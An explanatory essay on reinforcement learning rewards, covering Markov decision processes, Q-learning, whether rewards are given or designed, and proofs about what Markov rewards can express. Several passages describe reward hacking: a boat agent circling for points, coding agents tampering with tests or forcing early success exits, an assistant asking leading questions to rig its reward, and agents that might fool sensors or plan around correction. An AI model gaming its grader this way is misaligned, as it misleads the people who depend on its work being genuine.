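# Whether a learning agent's reward is given or designed, and what follows

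## What a reward function does in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. When the agent acts, it receives a number rather than the right answer, and over many repetitions it shifts towards actions that were followed by high numbers. Agents trained this way have beaten champions at Go and poker, and developers now use the method to teach large language models mathematics and coding, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues recount in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

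The reward function is the rule that produces the agent's numerical reward. The theory usually treats it as part of the problem, given to the agent as the rules of chess are given to a player. In most applications, though, a person has to write it and can get it wrong.

### States, actions and the return

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, which is a description of its situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and a reward arrives. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, write the whole thing as a list of six items:

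⟨S, A, T, γ, D₀, r⟩

S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. D₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function r assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. A single photograph of a ball in flight would not meet this condition, because it doesn't show the ball's speed.

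The reward function is one of six parts of a Markov decision process (MDP), and one can remove it without changing the others. Booth and colleagues write MDP\⟨γ, r⟩ for a task that has its states, actions and physics but is missing its discount factor, γ, and reward, r. They ask people to supply both.

A learning algorithm's environment is everything the algorithm cannot change at will. For a robot, this includes the motors and joints. In the standard formalism, it also includes whatever computes the reward, although *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) calls this convention "largely a matter of taste".

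A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training consists of improving it. The yardstick is the return, the sum of the rewards over time with each one shrunk by a factor γ for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 takes three steps and receives the rewards 0, 0 and 1. Its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A second route, which gives a reward of 0.5 on the first step and nothing afterwards, has a return of 0.5, so the first route is better. At γ = 0.5, the first route's return falls to 0.25 while the second's stays at 0.5, so the second route is better. Changing γ can therefore change the best behaviour even when the rewards stay the same.

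Because the return is a sum, repeated small rewards can outweigh a single large one. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Even 0.1 on every step adds up to 1 at γ = 0.9, more than the discounted value of a single reward of 1 on the third step. People who write rewards one situation at a time tend to forget this.

Outcomes also depend on chance, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a small driving example. A safe trip has a return of 10, a crash has −50, and staying parked has 0. A policy that finishes the trip nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

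### How the algorithm uses the number

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, trained their agents with Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms and a good one to follow by hand. The agent keeps a table, Q, with an entry for every pair of state and action. Each entry is an estimate of the discounted reward to come if the agent takes that action in that state and acts as well as it can from then on. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry. With a small probability it acts at random instead, so that it keeps finding out about actions it would otherwise neglect. After each step it corrects one entry:

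new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state)]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. On the first trip along the three-step route, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every entry starting at zero, the first two corrections change nothing, because there is no reward yet and the entries ahead are all zero. The last entry rises to 0.5. On the second trip it rises to 0.75, and the middle entry rises to 0.225 because the entry ahead of it is no longer zero. The first entry stays at zero until the third trip, when it rises to about 0.10. After many trips the three entries settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the 0.81 is the return calculated earlier.

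The reward's influence spreads back along the route by one step per trip. This is slow when the route is long, and the agent learns nothing from a reward it never reaches. Dharna and colleagues note that victory in the dungeon game NetHack is so rare that a reward for victory alone gives a learner nothing usable. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards along the way to guide learning towards a goal that is rarely rewarded directly.

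Other algorithms replace the table with a neural network, or adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when a high return follows it. In all of them the reward is just a number. Reinforcement learning theory and algorithms are "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", Singh and colleagues write, apart from a requirement that the numbers stay within bounds. The r in the update could come from a thermometer, a game's scoreboard, a person clicking a button or a program that runs tests. Singh and colleagues consider this a strength because one framework covers so many cases, but also a weakness because it defers the question of what the reward ought to be. A designer can't tell from the update that the reward is wrong, and a mistaken reward can train an agent as smoothly as a correct one.

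### What people want and what they wrote

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment defines an MDP's states, actions and transitions, while the task designer has to craft the reward, often from only a description of the goal. In one of their examples, a common test problem, the designer wants a simulated robot to walk. The reward adds terms for survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for control effort.

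The intended objective is what the people responsible want the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The designed reward is the function the agent actually trains on, here the sum of three terms. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two, r* for the designer's preferences and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises in their place. Much research overlooks the difference. Muslimani and colleagues complain that reward design gets little attention because people assume a well-defined reward already exists.

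Some of the gap is harmless. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, doesn't change how policies rank. A difference is a reward error if it changes which behaviour scores best. The driving example contains such an error if the car's best driving still crashes one time in ten. The designed reward then favours driving, with an average return of 4 against 0 for parking, but Muslimani and colleagues point out that a person would probably rather leave the car parked. The designer's penalty for crashing was heavy but still too small. Few people would see from the −50 alone that, at this crash rate, the return for a crash would have to be below −90 for parking to score higher.

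A reward function is valid if the policy that maximizes it is also the best by the intended objective. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* sets a stricter condition, that any two policies with the same reward should be equally good at the task. The stricter condition is useful because training often stops short of the best policy, and then the ranking of weaker policies matters too.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent gains designed reward in a way that fails or harms the intended objective. In the usual example, recounted by Dharna and colleagues, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that also awards points for hitting targets along the course. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them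 each time they came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The boat collected the reward exactly as written, so "hacking" is a misleading word for what it did. It earned more from a steady supply of small rewards than it would have from finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in other places or if there had been no lagoon. The same scoring rule might have been fine on another course, so it makes little sense to judge a reward function without looking at the environment it will operate in.

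*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. An informal definition is enough to recognise the problem in language models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers train coding agents on real software. The agent gets a repository and a bug report, and hidden tests run on the code it returns. These tests are a proxy for a correct fix and serve as the grader (the test, program or model that scores the work and so produces the reward). An agent can also pass by tampering with the tests, writing code that recognises their particular inputs, or making the program exit early with a success status, and training will reinforce these just as it would a real fix.

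### The Hungry-Thirsty gridworld

In a boat race or a bug fix, nobody has an exact statement of the intended objective to compare with the reward. Singh and colleagues built a small artificial task, Hungry-Thirsty, that has one. It is a gridworld, a simulated grid on which the agent moves one square at a time. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves, so the agent has to go through the gaps. The two corners are chosen at random for each new agent and stay fixed for its whole life, which makes twelve possible layouts.

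The agent has six actions: moving in each of the four compass directions, eating, and drinking. Eating works only on the food square, and only when the agent is not thirsty. It relieves hunger for one time step. Drinking works only on the water square and ends thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 on each step, so after ten steps on average. Success is the number of time steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly add to this count, but an agent must drink to do well.

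The original grid was 6 × 6, and each agent lived for 75,000 continuous steps. Booth and colleagues used both that size and a 4 × 4 grid, in episodes of 200 steps. On the small grid, food and water are between 3 and 9 steps apart. If every move succeeds, an agent that has just drunk has about a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of reaching the food before it becomes thirsty again in the nearest layouts, and about a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) in the farthest. On the large grid, the distance can be as much as 16 steps, which lowers the chance to about 19 percent. The best policy is still easy to describe: when thirsty, go to the water and drink, and otherwise go to the food and eat.

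The agent's state consists of its square and two yes-or-no facts, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. On the 4 × 4 grid that makes 16 × 4 = 64 states. The reward looks only at the two facts, so a complete reward function for this world is four numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Not hungry** | c | d |

Booth and colleagues write the reward function as [a, b, c, d], with one value for each combination of hunger and thirst. Using the success count directly as the reward gives [0, 0, 1, 1], which is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. A designer who wants to encourage drinking can set b, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, above a, the reward for being both. There are endless other choices, and people and search programs have tried some of them in experiments.

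The table leaves out the agent's location, which limits what a designer can express. The agent receives b both when it is on its way from the water to the food and when it stays at the water and keeps drinking, so no choice of b can reward one more than the other. The number c matters less often, because the agent receives it only when it becomes thirsty on the same step as a meal, which happens at about one meal in ten.

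The discount factor, γ, is formally part of the task, but Booth and colleagues observe that practitioners usually choose it themselves, much as they choose a learning rate. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) stress that the discount factor plays no part in the measure of success, so a step without hunger counts as one whether it comes early or late. For an agent at the start of its life with γ = 0.99, however, a reward of 1 that lies 150 steps ahead is worth about 0.22. Even [0, 0, 1, 1] therefore gives the agent a slightly different quantity to maximise from the one its designer counts.

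## Deciding whether the reward is given or must be chosen

Researchers commonly write that the environment gives the agent its reward. The sentence can mean three things, and they don't always hold together.

The claim that a reward is "given" can be read in three ways. The formal reading is that the reward function is part of the problem's definition, as it is in every Markov decision process. The causal reading is that some process outside the learning algorithm produces the reward and passes it in, which an engineer can check for a particular system by tracing where the number comes from. The normative reading is that the reward came with the situation, so nobody had to choose it and nobody is responsible for it. In Hungry-Thirsty, the formal and causal readings are correct and the normative one is false, because a person chooses the four reward values.

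A paper can easily shift from treating the reward as given to treating it as designed. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which deals with systems of several learning agents, describes a reward as feedback that the environment gives after an action. It then requires the reward function to reflect the task's goals accurately, and warns that a poorly defined one can lead to unintended behaviour. This requirement only makes sense if someone designs the reward function, but the paper's definition of a reward doesn't mention a designer.

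*Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) discusses this omission. It quotes a description of the reward signal as "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved", and asks what that could mean in a formalism that contains only an agent and an environment, since the reward seems to require a third party.

"Given" can also mean that the learner knows the reward function in advance. In the textbook chapter *13.1 Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent starts with only the possible states and actions, and has to discover the transitions and the reward function by acting. So a designer can choose a reward and still leave the agent to find out what it is.

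Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, argues that researchers have focused far too much on how to maximise a reward signal efficiently and have neglected where the signal comes from, who designs it and how. Mathewson argues that it comes from humans, even in the simplest exercises. In Cart Pole, for example, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, and does better the longer the pole stays up. That reward is part of the environment's code, both in the original program and in the current version in Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments. A student who loads Cart Pole gets the reward along with the physics, so the two look equally given, although the physics models something in the world and the reward reflects someone's opinion of what the pole should do.

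### Where the agent stops

In the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count everything the agent cannot change "arbitrarily" as part of the environment, including the computation of reward. Their reason, quoted in the blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, is that this computation "defines the task facing the agent", so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

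Suppose a Q-learning agent could set its own reward, and set it to 1 for every action in every state. Every entry in its table would converge to the same value, all policies would be equally good, and the agent would have nothing to learn. Sutton and Barto's rule that an agent can't change its reward arbitrarily is therefore a condition for having a task at all. The rule doesn't specify where the reward is physically computed or who wrote the computation.

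Because of the word "arbitrarily", the rule excludes only the power to set the reward directly. An agent can still influence its reward, which is the purpose of learning, and it may know exactly how the reward is computed. For example, a chess player who knows all the rules still has to win the game.

This puts the boundary between learner and environment well inside an animal's skin. Singh, Barto and colleagues redrew the usual diagram in their 2010 paper to make this clear, dividing the environment into two parts. The external environment is the world around the animal, including its food, water and other animals. The internal environment consists of systems inside the animal but outside the learner, such as its muscles and the circuits that generate its reward signals. The learner makes decisions, and the muscles turn them into actions on the world. In this picture, all of an animal's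 reward signals arise inside the animal.

Singh and colleagues also borrow the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between a reward, which is an object or event that makes an animal come back for more, and the reward signal, which neurons in the brain produce. The number in reinforcement learning corresponds to the signal. The same piece of fruit can produce a strong signal in a hungry monkey and a weak one in a monkey that has just eaten, so the fruit alone can't be the source of the number. The signal doesn't require an outside reward either. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without one. Singh and colleagues trace the appeal partly to the puzzles themselves, but the signal still came from inside the monkeys.

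This correction does not change the formal framework, as they note, because the learning algorithm still receives a number that it did not set. But it does change the causal explanation, because explaining why an animal finds something rewarding now requires examining the animal as well as the thing.

### Goldberg's objection

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, objects to putting the reward in the environment. He argues that the world only changes state, as when a ball crosses a line or a share price falls, and the agent interprets the change as good or bad. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* develops this argument by comparing reward to colour. Photons exist outside the brain, but the brain constructs colour from the signals it receives. In the same way, an agent has to infer reward from what it observes, so the reward mechanism belongs in the agent.

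Singh and colleagues had already proposed something close to this as a description of animals. They use "agent" for the learner alone, which leaves the reward circuits outside it. Goldberg's argument is more natural if "agent" means the whole creature. A good part of the disagreement is about what "agent" includes.

Goldberg concedes that existing algorithms would still work. In the standard notation, the environment responds to an action with a new state s′ and a reward r. In Goldberg's version, it responds with only s′, and the agent computes a number f(s, a, s′) itself. If f always equals r, every update uses the same number as before, and the agent learns the same policy. The agent in Hungry-Thirsty already observes whether it is hungry and thirsty, so a programmer could move the four-number table from the environment's code to the agent's and get identical results.

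The two versions differ when the reward depends on something the agent can't see. If a coding agent's work is judged by hidden tests, for example, a function inside the agent that has access only to the submitted code can't reproduce the verdict and has to estimate it. An advantage of Goldberg's notation is that the designer must state what the reward is computed from. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) uses a convention between the two, in which the reward comes from outside the agent but is part of what the agent perceives, alongside its other observations.

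Mathewson points out that researchers can compare several agents on one scale when the reward is external. If each agent has its own reward, they can't make that comparison, but whoever builds the environment no longer has to design a reward for it.

Somebody still has to design the agent's built-in reward. A popular candidate is surprise, meaning the error in the agent's predictions of what it will observe. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* objects that the night sky is among the most predictable things, so an agent rewarded for surprise would take little interest in it. Yet people have studied it for millennia. This objection may not apply to every version of the idea, but it shows that a designer can choose a poor built-in reward as easily as a poor external one.

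There is a further danger if the agent works out its reward as it goes along, because its actions can affect the answer. Suppose an assistant doesn't yet know whether its user wants to train for a marathon or take a daily walk. It can earn a return of 2 if the goal is the marathon and 8 if the goal is walking. An honest question is equally likely to get either answer, so its expected return is 5. A leading question that always gets the answer "walking" has a return of 8, so training will favour it.

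*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* analyses this kind of manipulation, along with agents that refuse to learn what their reward is. It defines two properties that a safe learning procedure should have. The procedure is unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. It is uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment, such as what the user wanted before the assistant said anything. Every uninfluenceable procedure is also unriggable, and the reverse is true when the range of possible environments is large enough. Sutton and Barto's condition therefore applies here to the facts that determine the reward, which must be outside the agent's control even if the agent computes the reward itself.

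### Measuring the reward in the world

Sutton has since argued for rewards that depend less on human opinion. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call human prejudgement, as when an expert scores a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. The score reflects what the expert expects to happen, so an agent trained on such scores can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues.

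"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues for grounded rewards, which are signals that arise from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor's on exam results, and a climate agent's on measured carbon dioxide. People can supply grounded signals too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives evidence about a consequence, which an expert who has only read the recipe can't do.

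Silver and Sutton's best example of learning from an outside check is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. That system accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether an expert likes the approach. AlphaProof is evidence that an outside check can take a learner well beyond its human examples, but it is weaker evidence about health or education, where there is no such check. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded on closed problems with precisely defined rewards and did not extend to open-ended ones.

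They also recognise that an agent with one fixed signal, such as profit or steps walked, would make a poor general assistant, so they sketch a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and output a single number. If the user asked to get fitter, the number would be some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction would then tune the network. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals as the lower-level one.

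Calling the reward "some function of" steps, heart rate and sleep leaves open how to weight them. For example, leaving heart rate aside, one weekly routine might average 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep a day, and another 6,000 steps and 8 hours. If the reward is one point per thousand steps plus one point per hour of sleep, the routines score 18 and 14, and the agent will push the user to walk more and sleep less. At four points per hour of sleep, they score 36 and 38, and the agent will push the other way. Even perfectly accurate measurements would not help to decide between one point and four.

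Steven Byrnes (2025) criticizes this part of the proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents but disputes that rewards of this kind would make them do what their users want. If "steps taken" means steps registered on a wearable tracker, an agent could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If "sleep" means whatever a sensor records as sleep, drugging the user would count. The user states the goal in ordinary language, but a computer has to calculate the reward, so someone has to decide what counts as a step.

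Silver and Sutton would presumably reply that the user's feedback will correct such mistakes. Byrnes pictures their two-level scheme as a reward function that weights a hundred measurements, with "good" and "bad" buttons for setting the weights. If every setting leads a capable agent to behave dangerously, a cleverer way of choosing among them won't help.

That "every" is a strong claim, and Byrnes supports it with examples rather than a proof. Byrnes also warns that this reading of a vague passage may be wrong. The tracker example assumes much less, only that the agent can get hold of a tracker. However, a user who found the tracker on a paint shaker would certainly press "bad". Byrnes accepts that retraining after such discoveries works well today, but expects it to fail once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it.

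The two sides nearly agree on the narrower question of whether a grounded reward is given or designed. Silver and Sutton's network selects and combines signals, but somebody has to build and train it. Grounding bases a reward on better evidence than an expert's guess, but people still have to decide which evidence counts and how much.

### Five rewards

The rewards that people call "given" differ a great deal in how much choice went into them.

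To master Go, Google DeepMind used a reward of 0 on every move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is about as close to a given reward as an artificial system gets, because Go players had settled what winning means long before computers existed. Mathewson notes that the developers still had to make a decision. Go's rule sets disagree in rare cases about who has won, so computer Go uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which produce a definite score for any game. The rules of Go also don't require anyone to use winning as the reward. A developer who wants a practice partner for beginners might prefer a program that keeps the game close, and +1 for a win would then be a reward error.

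Silver and Sutton list a company's profit among the signals in which the world abounds. Accountants calculate profit by rules that the agent's developer didn't write, but the developer still chooses the discount factor, γ. Suppose that skipping maintenance adds $2 million to profit this quarter and subtracts $5 million four quarters later. With γ = 0.75 per quarter, the later loss counts as about $1.6 million, so skipping maintenance is the better policy. With γ = 0.9, the loss counts as about $3.3 million, so doing the maintenance is better. The owners may also want things that the accounts don't measure, such as obeying the law when no one is checking.

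An animal's reward is given. No person chose what a rat finds rewarding. Evolution shaped the circuits, and the rat can't rewrite them. But if an engineer builds a robot that copies the rat, the robot's reward must still be chosen. Singh and colleagues describe a common way of building motivation into artificial agents, which goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. The agent monitors variables like its fuel level and temperature, and is rewarded for bringing them back into range. An engineer has to pick the variables and the ranges.

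The reward for a driving robot must be chosen, because a road has no reward in it and, as Mathewson puts it, "we do not program the world". Even a racing game, which has a finish line and an official winner, leaves its developers with choices about reward. When Sony AI trained an agent to beat champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo, its developers rewarded progress around the track and penalized going out of bounds, hitting a wall or losing traction. Against a fast opponent, the agent learned to follow the car in front, which earned plenty of progress without the risk of a crash. The developers then added a reward for overtaking. The game could supply the position and speed of every car, but the developers could not work out from that data how much an overtake was worth. Designers of a robot for real roads face the same problem and must also work with imperfect sensors.

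The coding tasks on which developers train language models often come packaged with tests, much as Cart Pole comes with its reward, but on a larger scale. For a team that loads thousands of these packages, the reward is given in the formal sense, because it is part of the task, and in the causal sense, because it comes from outside the team. It is also designed, because a package author whom the team may never have met decided which behaviour the tests check, whether a partial fix earns any reward, and whether the agent can write to the test files. If the agent can, training may reinforce tampering, and the team ends up with the resulting model even if someone else wrote the tests.

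Mathewson reports an objection that applies to these packages, which is that nobody asks where the labels come from in supervised learning, so there is no reason to ask where rewards come from. Mathewson replies that supervised learning researchers do ask, and that they examine the question better than reinforcement learning researchers do. They publish "cards" that document their models and datasets. A grader could also have a card, stating who wrote it, what it checks and what it is known to miss. Mathewson would also want to know whether the people who design a reward will have to live with the agent's behaviour, because often they won't.

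### What to ask about a reward

To decide whether a reward is given or designed, it helps to ask who could change the number. If a member of the team could change it by editing a file, the reward is designed, even if the notation suggests otherwise. Sometimes nobody on the team can change it, as with the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air or the marks that an exam board awards. In that case it helps to ask who decided to use the quantity as a reward, since that person can choose differently. Another learning agent may also be able to change the number, which complicates matters. Whether any single number could express the goal, as the reward hypothesis holds, is a separate question.

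*Would changing the reward change the task, or only the measurement?* Replacing a step counter that reads too high with an accurate one doesn't change the task. Rewarding hours of sleep instead of steps creates a new task, and the people responsible for the intended objective should make that decision, not whoever maintains the sensors.

Standard theory makes this question hard to ask because it uses the same number to update the agent's estimates and to define what the agent is supposed to maximise. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes separating these roles. An animal's reward signal is then evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the animal's mind is really trying to obtain, roughly as the image on the retina is evidence about distance. This is a philosophical account of natural minds, and it remains contested what, if anything, basic value is,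 but the mathematics is useful to an engineer. A simple learner that keeps a table of estimates still arrives at the right values if the signal is noisy but correct on average, but not if the signal is systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx's example of a misleading signal is one that responds to sugar in a creature whose real target is healthy eating.

If a step counter is off by 300 steps in either direction at random, the errors cancel out over many days. But if it counts a wave of the arm as a step, an agent rewarded for recorded steps can learn to recommend waving. An error that the agent's behaviour can make larger is more than a measurement problem, because it changes which behaviour scores best.

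*Can the agent's actions affect whatever computes its reward?* Sutton and Barto's boundary between agent and environment doesn't prevent this. It assumes that the agent can't set its reward at will, but it allows the agent to act on anything in the environment, including the grader. In the formalism, a repository with overwritten tests is another state with a high reward. Someone therefore has to inspect the actual setup to find out whether the agent can write to the test files, whether the grader runs on the same machine, and whether the agent could gain access to the sensor. Engineers can fix some of these problems by moving the grader to a computer the agent can't access. They can't isolate a user whose satisfaction is the reward, because the agent's job is to talk to that user.

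## Checking that the goal can be written as a reward

Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), this assumption is central to the field's theory and applications.

The reward hypothesis hardly matters when the reward is effectively given, as it is in Go. But someone choosing a reward for a hospital delivery robot needs to know whether any correct reward exists, because if none does, adjusting the numbers won't produce one.

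In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) turned this into a question with a mathematical answer. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, maximises whatever reward she writes. They asked whether Alice can always find a Markov reward that conveys the task. Such a reward depends only on the present step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state), and standard algorithms work with rewards of this kind.

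### Three ways to state a task

Whether a goal can be written as a reward depends on what counts as a task, and Abel and colleagues consider three possibilities. Alice might divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses this task if all the acceptable policies have the same return and every unacceptable policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

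Alice might instead rank the policies. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, saying only that the best policy reaches the goal quickly leaves open whether standing still forever is better than walking into the fire. A ranking can settle this. The order of the weaker policies matters because training often doesn't reach the best one, as Skalse and Abate (2024) also note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*.

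Finally, Alice might rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. This lets her say, for example, that the agent should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or at least get to a halfway point within twenty.

Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express. Some of these cases are unimportant. For example, no reward can rank one policy above another if they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, because their returns are always equal. Few designers would want to rank them anyway. Other cases are sensible instructions, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

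### A proof with two corridors

Suppose the hospital robot travels back and forth between two corridors, A and B, starting in A. In each corridor it keeps either left or right, so there are two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. The staff don't mind which side it uses, provided it uses the same side in both corridors. Always-left (LL) and always-right (RR) are therefore acceptable, but left in A and right in B (LR) and the reverse (RL) are not.

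A Markov reward for this world is four numbers: a_L and a_R for keeping left or right in corridor A, and b_L and b_R for corridor B. The robot is in A on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in B on the steps between. With discounting, its visits to A add up to 1/(1 − γ²) and its visits to B to γ/(1 − γ²), which are 5.26 and 4.74 at γ = 0.9. The four returns are therefore:

G(LL) = 5.26 a_L + 4.74 b_L

G(RR) = 5.26 a_R + 4.74 b_R

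G(LR) = 5.26 a_L + 4.74 b_R

G(RL) = 5.26 a_R + 4.74 b_L

The returns of the two uniform policies add up to the same four terms as the returns of the two mixed ones:

G(LL) + G(RR) = G(LR) + G(RL)

Suppose that LL and RR are both optimal, with a return of M. The left side is then 2M, so the mixed policies' returns must also add up to 2M. Neither can be higher than M, the highest available return, so both must equal M. Any reward that makes both uniform policies optimal therefore makes the mixed policies optimal too. The looser version of the task also fails, because if LL and RR each beat both mixed policies, the left side would be larger than the right.

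The argument holds for any γ, because it works with any two visit totals in place of 5.26 and 4.74. Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent must take a different action in each state, and report that no reward function can express it, whatever the discount factor or transition function.

A designer could simply tell the robot to keep left, with a reward of 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right. This makes LL the best policy, with a return of 10. But the mixed policies then have returns of 5.26 and 4.74, while RR, which the staff would be perfectly happy with, has a return of 0. A robot that starts out always keeping right will get a higher return by becoming inconsistent, and if training stops early it may stay inconsistent.

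The proofs in the paper also provide a quick test. If a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, you can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. Getting from LL to RR takes two changes, and the policy in between is mixed, so it falls outside the set. "Always move in the same direction" fails for the same reason.

### Finding the reward when one exists

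Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a correct reward or reports that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, it first lists their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then calculates how often each acceptable policy and each neighbour takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Each policy's return is a sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these discounted counts, as in the four lines above. The algorithm searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and put them above every neighbour by the largest possible margin ε. This search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

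If the largest margin is above zero, the rewards express the task. Checking the neighbours is enough because a series of one-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to the best one, and the series must pass through a neighbour. In the corridors, LL must beat LR by ε and RR must beat RL by ε. Adding these conditions and using the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

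When Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, they found sets that no reward could express in nearly every setting they tried. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably a poor guide to the tasks people want done, but the result shows that failures aren't confined to specially built examples.

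They also tested a reward that the algorithm had produced. In a grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 percent chance of slipping sideways, they counted only two very cautious policies as acceptable. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire moves in a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it onwards. Q-learning quickly found one of them with the algorithm's reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

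The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the length of the task's description, which can be enormous. With six actions in each of its 64 states, even the small Hungry-Thirsty grid has 6⁶⁴ deterministic policies, or about 6 × 10⁴⁹, which is too many to rank. Alice also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a correct reward in each of two environments but no single reward that is correct in both. And if the rewards must come from a short list, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether a correct one exists becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

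### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from outcomes instead of policies. It defines a goal as a preference among histories and among lotteries over histories. A history records what an observer saw and what the agent did. The observer can be the agent itself or a designer who sees more than the agent does. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, its histories are always preferable.

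They prove that a Markov reward matching these preferences exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally meets this condition, unlike someone who can't compare them. A hospital manager may be unable to say whether faster deliveries are better than quieter wards. A reward function will still rank them or treat them as equal, because any two numbers can be compared, so the manager can't leave the question open.

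Transitivity means that a designer who prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3 also prefers route 1 to route 3. A committee that votes by majority can violate this even if each member's preferences are transitive. It might prefer route 1 to route 2, route 2 to route 3, and route 3 to route 1. No reward fits such a cycle, since route 1 would need a higher return than itself, and the robot would have no best route to learn.

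Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. A goal that limits an average can violate this. Suppose the robot should make as many deliveries as possible with no more than one breakage a day on average. A fast plan makes 20 deliveries with 2 breakages, a slow plan makes 10 with 1, and a gentle plan makes 6 with none. The slow plan is preferred to the fast one, which exceeds the limit. But a daily coin toss between fast and gentle averages 13 deliveries and 1 breakage, while a toss between slow and gentle averages 8 deliveries and half a breakage. Both tosses stay within the limit, so the one that includes the fast plan is preferred. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can express the goal.

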